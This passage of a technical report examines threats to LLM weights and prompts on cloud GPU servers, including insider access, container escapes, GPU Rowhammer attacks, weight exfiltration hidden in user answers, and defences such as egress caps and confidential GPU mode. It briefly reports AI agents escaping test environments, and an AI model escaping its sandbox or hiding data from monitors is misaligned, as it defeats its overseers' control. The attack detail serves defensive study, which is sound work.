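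Subtle changes would be harder to notice than bad medical advice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes an example from Eclypsium's report in which a coding model becomes more likely to weaken certificate validation, the check that a program is connected to the right server. A programmer might accept such code without suspecting the model. Eclypsium presents this as a possibility, so it is weaker evidence than the Taiwan and chest-pain tests. Geller also describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker who already has root there doesn't need the DPU.

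Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration and welcomed the research, but its spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and said Nvidia had found nothing in them that the industry didn't already know. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks, which supports Nvidia's point that the method is old. The method can still work on a new server if nobody has turned on the protection against it, and Eclypsium told CNN that the controls' effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

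Eclypsium believes that states such as China, Russia and the United States could carry out a targeted attack of this kind, and that the method could apply to other manufacturers' hardware. Eclypsium sells protection against firmware attacks, so it benefits when people worry about them. The demonstration shows only that someone with access to a management processor on a server with weak settings can change a model's answers without logging in to the machine that runs it. CNN's report doesn't mention any real attack of this kind.

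### A person with physical access

A person who can open the server can remove disks, connect a keyboard or plug in a device that uses DMA. Disk encryption protects the data on the disks, a locked boot configuration makes it harder to start different software, and the IOMMU can limit which memory the new device can access. None of these measures stops someone from recording the electrical signals between the server's components.

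PCIe is the easiest of the GPU's connections to tap, because someone can place a measuring device between the connector and the card or module that plugs into it. Gu and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that attackers can reconstruct deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. Hu and colleagues (2020) inferred a model's architecture from patterns in the traffic. Zhu and colleagues (2021) recovered complete models, including the weights, by decoding the data and commands that the CPU sent to the GPU.

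Both studies predate confidential GPU mode, which encrypts this traffic, and used models that were tiny by today's standards. The principle still applies to large language models on a server without that mode, but someone who attaches a recorder after the weights have loaded has to wait for the next restart and then capture data at up to 63 GB a second. A recorder on one of the company's four GPUs would get only that GPU's 35 GB, a quarter of the model.

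Prompts are easier to record because the token IDs of every request cross the PCIe link and take up only tens of kilobytes. If the server offloads KV caches to system memory, those cross the link too. A host administrator wouldn't need a recorder, since the same data passes through transfer buffers that the host can read.

The GPU's own memory is much harder to tap. HBM is in the same package as the GPU chip, under protective layers and with densely packed connections, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues describe such attacks as technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's confidential mode doesn't attempt to defend against them. Removing the GPU doesn't help an attacker either, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

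System memory is more exposed because it usually consists of modules that plug into the motherboard. The chips keep their contents for seconds after losing power, and longer if cooled first, so a thief may be able to move a module to another machine and read it. An attacker can also place an interposer, a small circuit board that intercepts signals, between a module and its socket. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, an attack that combines an interposer for current DDR5 memory with control of the server to replay old encrypted data to the CPU. DDRop targets servers that encrypt their memory. On a server without memory encryption, an interposer could capture prompts, keys and weights in plaintext as they passed between the CPU and the module.

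Data centres rely mainly on locked cages, cameras and visitor logs to prevent unauthorised physical access to servers. Those measures are effective against strangers, but a technician who replaces faulty memory modules has a legitimate reason to open the server.

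## How someone gains the host's privileges, and how clouds restrict them

Like that technician, most people who could misuse a host's privileges have them because their jobs require it. Anyone else has to gain them first, usually by taking over an employee's account or exploiting a flaw in the server's software, firmware or memory chips.

### People whose jobs give them access

The cloud provider's engineers build, install and repair the hypervisor and firmware on a rented server. Some may be able to log in to a running host. Others never log in but write the software that hosts run, and a malicious change in one hypervisor update could reach thousands of servers.

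The provider often rents space in a building that another company operates. That company's staff look after the power, cooling and locks, and may swap parts on request. They usually have no account on the servers, but they can open the racks. Anyone who can plug a cable into the management network may be able to connect to every BMC on it.

Sometimes the model runs on a customer's own premises. A hospital that doesn't want medical notes to leave the building may license the company's model and run it on its own machines. The hospital's administrators have root on the host and physical access to it. They could probably already read the notes that go into the prompts, so those are hardly more exposed than before. The weights, however, are on a machine run by people the model's owner doesn't employ and can't vet. Without hardware protection, the owner has to rely on a contract to protect the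 weights.

### How outsiders acquire the same access

Stealing credentials requires no flaw in the server. An attacker who tricks an engineer into typing a password on a fake login page, or who infects the engineer's laptop, can do whatever the engineer can do, and the provider's logs will record the attacker's actions under the engineer's name. Hardware security keys defeat fake login pages, but not malware that takes over a session after the engineer has logged in.

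An attacker can also start as an ordinary customer and break out of a container or VM. In March 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, warned that attackers were already exploiting three flaws in VMware's hypervisors. Someone with administrator rights inside a VM could combine the flaws to take control of the host. The largest clouds run their own hypervisors, but VMware is common in private data centres.

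Firmware flaws can give an attacker control from below the hypervisor, and attackers have exploited such flaws outside demonstrations like Eclypsium's. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that many server makers use, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The flaw let someone who could connect to the BMC bypass the login.

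### RAND's five security levels

Few operators have the resources to defend against every possible attacker, so they need a way to specify which ones a deployment must withstand. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US research institute RAND. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors in its summary of the same title. For each vector, the researchers estimated which kinds of attacker could carry it out. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

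| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

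SL3 covers attacks by insiders, while attacks by states are covered only at higher levels. An ordinary rented server would have difficulty meeting even SL3 if the provider's staff can read its memory, however well the company renting it has protected its own accounts.

The levels are now widely used. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, assumed most of the audience had read the report. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts them to research know-how, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It lists 44 attack vectors and five matching levels.

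Other work concentrates on SL5, the top level. IFP, a US think tank, proposed a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres. Both treat SL5 as a goal. Operators who claim a lower level are generally assessing themselves.

### The container escape CVE-2025-23266

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which many AI services use to give containers access to GPUs. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could exploit the flaw with three lines of code to gain full root access to the host machine.

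When a container starts, the toolkit runs small setup programs called hooks, which have more rights than the container. A misconfiguration could allow an attacker to run their own code with those rights. Nvidia warned in an advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that an attacker could gain higher privileges, tamper with data and read confidential information. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The attacker needed only a low level of access, and nobody else had to open a file or click a link.

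Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters of servers. *PT-2025-29902* (2025), an entry in Positive Technologies' database of security flaws, lists all versions up to 1.17.7 of the toolkit and 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator as affected. CISA found no exploitation but rated the technical impact "total", according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, within days of the disclosure, so it doesn't cover any later attacks on servers without the fix.

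The attacker's reach depended on how the provider separated its customers. If several customers' containers shared one operating system, root on that machine exposed all of their prompts and weights. If each customer had a separate VM, an attacker who escaped a container would reach only that VM's operating system and would need a hypervisor flaw to get further. An operator can reduce the damage from the next container escape by never putting two customers' containers in the same VM.

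### Rowhammer: from flipped bits to root

Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness in memory chips, so they can work even if the container software has no mistakes. Each memory cell stores its bit as an electric charge. Every time the chip opens a row of cells to read it, a little charge leaks from the neighbouring rows. The chip regularly restores all the charges, within 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards, so the leakage normally does no harm. But a program that opens the same rows often enough between restorations can flip bits in rows it has no permission to access.

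*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration on an Nvidia GPU. It produced eight bit flips across four sections of memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 that clouds also rent out. The researchers used flips in a model's weights to make its answers much less accurate, but they couldn't read the model this way.

Three attacks published in 2026 went further by flipping bits in page tables, the lists that a GPU uses to translate each program's addresses into physical ones. Nvidia GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as ordinary data. If an attacker's program can make one of its own entries point to another page table, the program can rewrite that table and then read and write all of the GPU's memory.

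In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on an A6000 using a program with no special rights. They read a language model's weights from the memory of a running inference server. In another test, they changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking only the weights would not have revealed the attack, because the weights hadn't changed.

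Page-table entries can also point to system memory, so an attacker can use them to reach the rest of the machine from the GPU. Schneier on Security reported two attacks that took this route, GDDRHammer and GeForge. The IOMMU blocks it when enabled.

GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU use some of the driver's memory so that the GPU and driver can exchange messages. Lin and colleagues found that the driver didn't properly check these messages, and they used a false one to corrupt the operating system's memory and gain root. They found similar weaknesses in dozens of other places in the driver. Nvidia could block this last step by making the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, but that wouldn't prevent the bit flips.

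### Error correction, and how GPUThor got past it

Error-correcting codes (ECC) stopped all four attacks. With ECC on, these cards appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. The earlier attacks produced so few flips that two rarely fell within the same 16 bytes.

ECC takes up about 6% of a GDDR card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two unnamed cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

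*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC isn't enough either. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to evade the chip's built-in Rowhammer defence. GPUThor also evades it, but reads the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Works with the IOMMU on? | Works with ECC on? |
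|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged weights | Yes, because it stays in GPU memory | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Root | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Root | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root | Yes, but only with a rare triple flip if ECC is on | Yes |

The number of bit flips varies with the card as well as the method. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 202 flips in total on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. GPUThor caused the most flips on an RTX A5000, about 378,000 per gigabyte.

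At these rates, several flips sometimes land in the same 16-byte block. Across four cards with ECC off, GPUThor found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. ECC detects a double flip but can't correct it, so the GPU shuts down the program. ECC can mistake a triple flip for a single one and change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers used a triple flip to gain root even with the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked, but only with the IOMMU off. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program after detecting a double-flip error, and the attack needed less than one millisecond. In both cases, the attacker first needed about four days to find suitable memory cells. The takeover then took less than two minutes.

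Attackers who don't want data can use double flips to crash the card. On the A6000, hammering caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each required a reset. The researchers estimate that a cloud server would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day, assuming it takes about 20 minutes to recover each time.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* claims that the researchers used all four vulnerable models, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, to gain root with ECC on. The paper demonstrates this on only one A6000. The other cards were rented from a provider that didn't offer the option to turn ECC on. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack because it produced many more bit flips, but nobody has shown this.

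### Whether HBM is vulnerable

The Toronto researchers produced flips only on GPUs with GDDR6, whereas the company's H100s use HBM. The GPUThor team found no flips on an A10, an L4 or an L40, even though they use GDDR6, or on an A30, which uses HBM2. The GPUHammer website reports none on an A100 with HBM. None of these tests included an H100.

HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer, however. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in all six HBM2 chips tested. The researchers used FPGAs, programmable chips that can send commands to the memory directly, so they had far more control than a program on a GPU has. At least one of the HBM2 chips also had an undocumented defence that tracked which rows a program opened most often. The results don't show that a customer's program can flip bits in HBM on a working GPU.

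The Next Web also repeats a report that privilege escalation could still work on the A100. The paper says only that server GPUs from the A100 onwards can isolate a detected memory error so that it stops only the affected program, but still use a code that can miss a triple flip. An attacker would first have to produce a triple flip on an A100, and nobody has reported even a single flip on one.

The H100's HBM3 has an additional error-correcting code inside the memory chips, which makes a successful attack less likely, though Rowhammer attacks have succeeded despite similar codes in the DDR5 memory that CPUs use. On present evidence, the company has little reason to worry about Rowhammer on its H100s, but it has good reason not to serve a valuable model from an A6000 that it shares with strangers.

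### Nvidia's advice, and who is exposed

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on system-level ECC. On Hopper and Blackwell cards (the H100's generation and the next) that have ECC inside the memory chips, that ECC is always on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

The GPUThor team notified Nvidia on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia issued new advice in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among US researchers, Nvidia advises operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and review which users share a card. Nvidia also recommends its data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem, and the researchers argue that a complete fix requires stronger protection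 in future memory chips. They planned to release their code on 15 November 2026, after which copying the attack will take much less skill.

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU. Some clouds make this possible by letting several customers take turns on the same card. With passthrough, no other customer can run anything on the company's four H100s. Even if an attack worked, the attacker would probably gain root in the VM, because the driver runs there, and not on the physical host.

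The company can still let the attacker in by mistake. The Next Web notes that a downloaded model, a software package or an AI agent can run code on a GPU. It adds that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from one at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, both without using a hardware flaw.

### How clouds restrict their own staff

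Defences against outsiders don't stop an engineer who is allowed to log in, so Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the hosts of its Nitro system without a login for staff. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards, which leaves only a small hypervisor on the main CPU. According to AWS's documentation, engineers can maintain a host only through a fixed set of commands, none of which can read a customer's memory. The documentation also says that each command requires authorisation and is logged.

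A thief who steals an engineer's password therefore has no host account to log in to. In 2023, the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. AWS still writes the hypervisor and can replace it, so customers also have to trust AWS's process for approving new software. A customer with an ordinary VM can't check which version of the hypervisor it runs on.

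Other providers allow staff access in some cases, but only with approval. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval require the customer's consent before support engineers can view data. This requirement prevents access only if the engineer's account doesn't work until the customer agrees. Microsoft's documentation lists exceptions for some emergencies and for legal demands.

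Google also gives customers a log of what its staff do with their data and why. The log can deter an employee who expects to be caught, but an entry may appear only after the employee has copied the weights. The log also covers only access through tools that create log entries, so someone who altered the hypervisor to read a GPU's BAR could leave that step out.

| Measure | Does it prevent access? | Does it record access? |
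|---|---|---|
| Hosts without a staff login | Yes, unless someone alters or breaks into the host's software | Not by itself |
| Approval before access | Yes, until someone approves or an exception applies | Usually |
| Access logs | No | Yes, if the tool creates an entry and nobody deletes it |
| Independent audits | No | No, but auditors check samples of other records |

An auditor typically examines how a provider's controls worked over several months. The auditor can find that former employees kept their accounts or that managers approved every request without reading it, but can't establish that nobody read a particular server's memory on a given day.

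These measures depend on the provider, and smaller clouds may have few of them. On a customer's own premises, the people who would approve access and keep the logs may be the administrators the model's owner is worried about.

### Real incidents

Insiders have misused their access to cloud systems. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a US technology company, used his administrator rights in late 2020 to copy gigabytes of confidential data from its AWS and GitHub accounts. According to the US Department of Justice, he cut the retention period for certain logs to one day, helped investigate the theft, and anonymously demanded a ransom of almost $2 million. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023. Sharp worked for the cloud's customer rather than for AWS, so restrictions on AWS staff wouldn't have stopped him.

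Insiders have also stolen AI secrets without reading computer memory. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. He had copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

Model weights have also leaked, but as files. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The Mistral case is closest to the hospital example because the customer already had a copy of the weights.

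There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing weights from GPU memory, apart from researchers attacking their own machines. This may partly be because thieves have had easier options, such as downloading the weights file.

But a theft from memory could also go unnoticed. The company would still have its weights, the service would keep running, and a hypervisor that read the memory through the BAR would leave no trace inside the VM. A state or competitor that wanted to use the model privately would have no reason to publish it, and a company that discovered the theft might not announce it.

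Even a large provider may be unable to find out how a secret left its systems. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at US government agencies. Microsoft first said the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. In March 2024, it acknowledged that it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

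## What a copy of GPU memory is worth, and how it could leave the data centre

Someone who copies all the memory of the company's four H100s gets 320 GB of data without file names or labels. The 140 GB of weights are somewhere in it, along with the KV cache, the activations and the GPU's programs. A thief who can reassemble the weights has a working model that they can run on other hardware indefinitely. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains how the AI company protects its more capable models, adds that this also lets the thief escape the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

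### Turning raw memory back into a model

Each of the four GPUs holds a slice of every layer, so a copy of only three cards' memory would lack a quarter of each layer's weights and would not be a useful model. This is an obstacle for an attacker who can reach only one card, such as someone using GPUBreach, but a host administrator can read all four.

Joining the slices is fairly easy. Many companies serve their models with open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang, and the public source code shows which matrices these programs split by rows and which by columns. A thief who didn't know which GPU held which of the four slices would have only 24 orders to try.

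The thief also has to know how the bytes encode numbers. Two bytes may hold one 16-bit weight, two 8-bit weights or four 4-bit weights. The smaller formats usually come with scale factors, which are numbers the GPU multiplies each group of weights by. Only a few formats are in common use, and chip makers publish most of them for programmers to use. A wrong guess would generally produce numbers that don't look like weights.

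Finding where each matrix begins can take more work, because serving programs often merge several matrices into one or rearrange the numbers into the order the chip reads fastest. The source code of an open program shows how this is done, but if the company has written its own serving software, someone with only a copy of the GPU memory would have to work out the arrangement from the numbers.

Finally, the thief needs the architecture, including the number of layers and attention heads and the exact calculation in each layer. Meta publishes all this for Llama, but many developers keep theirs secret. RAND's report on algorithmic insights warns that design know-how is much harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and the people who work on the model. A competitor may already know enough or be able to hire someone who does.

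Keeping the architecture, number format and layout secret gives little protection against the host, because the inference program needs all three to run the model, and the host can find them in system memory.

Even if a thief reassembles the copy perfectly, it contains neither the training data nor the methods that produced the weights, so it is of limited help in training a better model. It also becomes outdated as the company releases new versions.

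### How long the transfer takes

Copying the weights from GPU memory to system memory can take less than a second. Sending them out of the building usually takes much longer, and the minimum time is

time = size ÷ outgoing rate.

A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, sending it takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes a million seconds, about 11.6 days.

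| Data | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days | 51 years |
| The company's weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 1.6 days | 7 years |
| KV cache of one 8,000-token prompt | 2.6 GB | 21 seconds | 44 minutes | 7 weeks |
| Text of the same prompt | 32 KB | Less than a millisecond | 0.03 seconds | 51 seconds |

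The slowest rate, 5 kilobits a second, comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposal for stopping hidden communication in data centres that inspectors don't trust. It calculates that a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years to leak at that rate. It argues for tolerating such a slow leak because sealing a data centre completely would cost vastly more.

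A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Operators compress models to run them more cheaply and need the compressed versions to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller this makes the model. The method replaces groups of weights with the closest entries from a short list of typical patterns, then compresses the remaining errors in the same way.

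Researchers shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to about a fourteenth of its size by cutting it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens of text, around 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. The repaired model lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B scored 48.5 on MMLU at 1.52 bits per weight, whereas its developers reported about 70 for the original. The researchers had given it only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the loss. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink by a factor of 160, but they base this on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals rather than on tests of the model's answers.

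Brown and colleagues then consider a data centre that inspects its outgoing traffic, so that a thief can't simply upload a file. The thief has already broken into the server and opens a large number of ordinary user accounts. The server then hides pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to those accounts. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s).

M is the size of the model and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the data that can carry hidden content.

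Suppose the thief has 10,000 accounts and can hide weights in a tenth of the data they receive. If each account gets ten pages of text and a 1 MB image a day, together they carry about 1 GB of hidden data a day. The company's 140 GB of weights would take about 136 days to send, while a version compressed to 10 GB would take about ten. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 26% to 91%. With text alone, even the compressed version would take about 11 months.

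The same researchers tested ways to make theft harder to commit or easier to trace. They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It needs few resources and survives moderate alteration, but it is useful only once the owner gets hold of the copy.

### What limits on outgoing traffic can stop

Egress limiting caps how much data can leave the part of a data centre where the weights are. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of compressing text with language models, gives the basic argument that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. This is difficult in practice because users' answers have to leave as well.

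If the company's model writes 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, its text answers amount to only about 20 KB a second. If outgoing data were capped at that rate, sending 140 GB would take 81 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance. A 10 GB version would take about six days. A service that produces images or video needs a much higher cap, so a thief could send the data out faster.

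*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers so that operators can lower the cap. This works because text is generally easier to compress than weights. For the most capable models, it suggests restricting output further by having a weaker model write the full answer and consult the stronger one through short exchanges with a fixed number of bits. Users would presumably get worse answers than if the stronger model wrote them directly.

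*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request, so that an infected server can't start sending data on its own. A thief with thousands of user accounts can still supply enough requests for the server to send the data out, so the paper recommends checking users' identities as well.

A traffic cap only works if the thief can't get around it. The company could set the cap inside its rented VM, but the hypervisor can copy memory from outside the VM and send it over the provider's own network. To stop a host administrator, the provider would have to enforce the cap on equipment that the administrator doesn't control. A technician with a storage device doesn't need the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 140 GB, and Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude insiders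 who can carry data away.

Even a strict cap hardly protects an individual prompt. At 20 KB a second, the 32 KB prompt could leave in under two seconds, and it would look no larger than a long answer. Copying every prompt would be harder. If one such prompt arrived each second, the uncompressed text alone would exceed the cap, but ordinary compression would probably bring it under.

Limits on outgoing traffic don't prevent tampering with weights in memory. Someone who alters them, as Eclypsium did, doesn't need to take any data out, and the altered answers leave the server as normal replies.

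### Which developers limit bandwidth

Anthropic appears to be the clearest public example. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its weights, and described them as more experimental than its other measures. It didn't publish the limits. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet that low. To set the limits, the company had already had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

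These controls were part of a security standard meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

In November 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* still cited Anthropic as using egress limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes related controls on where the weights can go. Technical rules prevent anyone from writing them to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks even if the sender has valid credentials. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. Unlike a bandwidth cap, such a list doesn't limit how fast data can leave.

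Anthropic's newer plans go beyond a cap, towards air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The company said in 2025 that these might eventually become necessary. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. The prototypes didn't focus on physical security.

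The roadmap also describes a prototype that checks whether outputs in Anthropic's live service come from a particular set of weights. If the check is precise enough, it could reveal data hidden in the outputs and changes to the weights, neither of which a bandwidth cap can detect. While building the prototype, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one extremely rare, harmless fault.

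### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes designing a whole data centre to meet SL5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The GPUs would presumably still compute on plaintext, so the design concentrates on who can reach them and what can leave the building.

RAND's design first divides the data centre into areas with strictly limited connections between them. An attacker who broke into the area that receives requests would still have to get through another boundary to reach the weights.

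A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data only one way, for example an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Even an attacker who controls the software at both ends can't send data the other way. But an inference service has to send out answers, so at least one link must lead outwards, and a diode on that link would carry pieces of the weights as well as answers.

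The protocols, which are the rules for exchanging messages between areas, therefore determine what may cross each boundary. RAND wants them to be formally verified, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that the design follows its specification. A proof covers every possible message, including ones a tester wouldn't think to try, but it can't correct a specification that allows too much or rule out physical effects that the specification omits. RAND also wants critical components to have as few functions as possible, down to the circuits, because simpler components are easier to verify.

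RAND concedes that such a centre wouldn't suit most users, because it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It would frustrate customers who want a model that can search the web, call other programs and improve every few weeks. Even replacing a faulty GPU could become a major procedure. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

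It also claims that operators could build these centres today with proven technology. That may be true of the individual parts, since militaries and power plants have used data diodes for years. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the cost and speed of a complete centre remain uncertain.

### Whether memory is the weakest point

Reading GPU memory is seldom the easiest way to steal a model. A host administrator who can do it may also be able to reach the encrypted disk and its key. The weights file on that disk is easier to use than a memory copy because it is complete and labelled, with no slices to join. Other copies of the weights may be less well protected. *Security* says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this will probably become rarer. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models were also files.

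Outsiders can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Brown and colleagues write that distilled models typically perform much worse than the original. A weaker imitation may still be good enough for a competitor. Brown and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues, which recovered the exact last layer of a model through its public interface, but not the rest of the weights.

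People who want to protect memory reply that a careful owner can stop weights from being copied out of storage. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its weights. In Nvidia's reference design for running models on a customer's premises, the weights arrive fully encrypted. Nvidia says the key is sent after a signed report shows that the machine is running the expected software in a protected environment. With these measures in place, the only plaintext weights outside the owner's own systems are in the memory of the machines running the model.

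The RAND report by Nevo and colleagues strongly recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep the host out of a running workload, at security levels SL4 and SL5. Irregular notes this recommendation in its announcement of a paper on confidential computing that it wrote with Anthropic.

This is a particular problem for developers that rent their computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the weights can be no more secure than the company providing the computers. Anthropic's standard is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies offer Anthropic's models through their clouds. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, access approval and protections against insiders.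 Those controls make it riskier for one employee to steal the weights, but they offer much less protection if the provider itself decides to steal them, unless the hardware prevents the provider from reading them.

The objection is right that locking down GPU memory first would be a poor use of the security budget for a company whose weights are on several laptops. It is also right that no protection on the server prevents distillation, because the attacker uses answers that the company sells.

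The reply is right about the hospital. If the company delivers its model encrypted and controls the key, the hospital's administrators can't use the file on disk, so they would have to get the weights from the memory of a machine they own. The two sides also disagree less about disk keys than they appear to, because hardware that keeps the host out of system memory protects both the key and the weights there.

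To protect prompts, an operator may need to secure GPU memory first. If the gateway keeps no logs and the server doesn't write its KV cache to storage, there is no file of prompts to steal, and an attacker can't learn what users asked by imitating the model.

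## How confidential GPU mode shuts out the host

Nvidia introduced confidential GPU mode with the H100 in 2023 to stop the host from reading or changing what a customer runs on the card. The mode requires a confidential VM, whose memory the CPU keeps private from the hypervisor using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU protects the weights and prompts in the VM, the GPU protects them in its own memory, and encryption protects them as they move between the two.

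Suppose the company now serves a smaller model, with eight billion weights, from a single H100. The 16 GB weights file is on the provider's disk, encrypted with a key that only the company has.

### Locking the GPU's memory and registers

The provider's engineers switch the GPU into confidential mode from the host or through the BMC. The card keeps the setting until someone changes it, and any change takes effect only when the GPU resets. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the reset locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has erased it. If the host later switches the mode off to read the weights, the reset therefore erases them first.

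During the same reset, the firmware sets up a firewall against requests that arrive over PCIe. The firewall blocks all outside access to the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that will contain the weights, activations and KV cache, so the host can no longer reach it through the BAR. It also hides most of the control registers, because a host that could change them might be able to undo the other protections.

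Gu and colleagues wrote a program to test how many registers remain visible. It reads the H100's whole register window from the host, four bytes at a time. The window covers 16 MB, so one scan takes 4,194,304 reads.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
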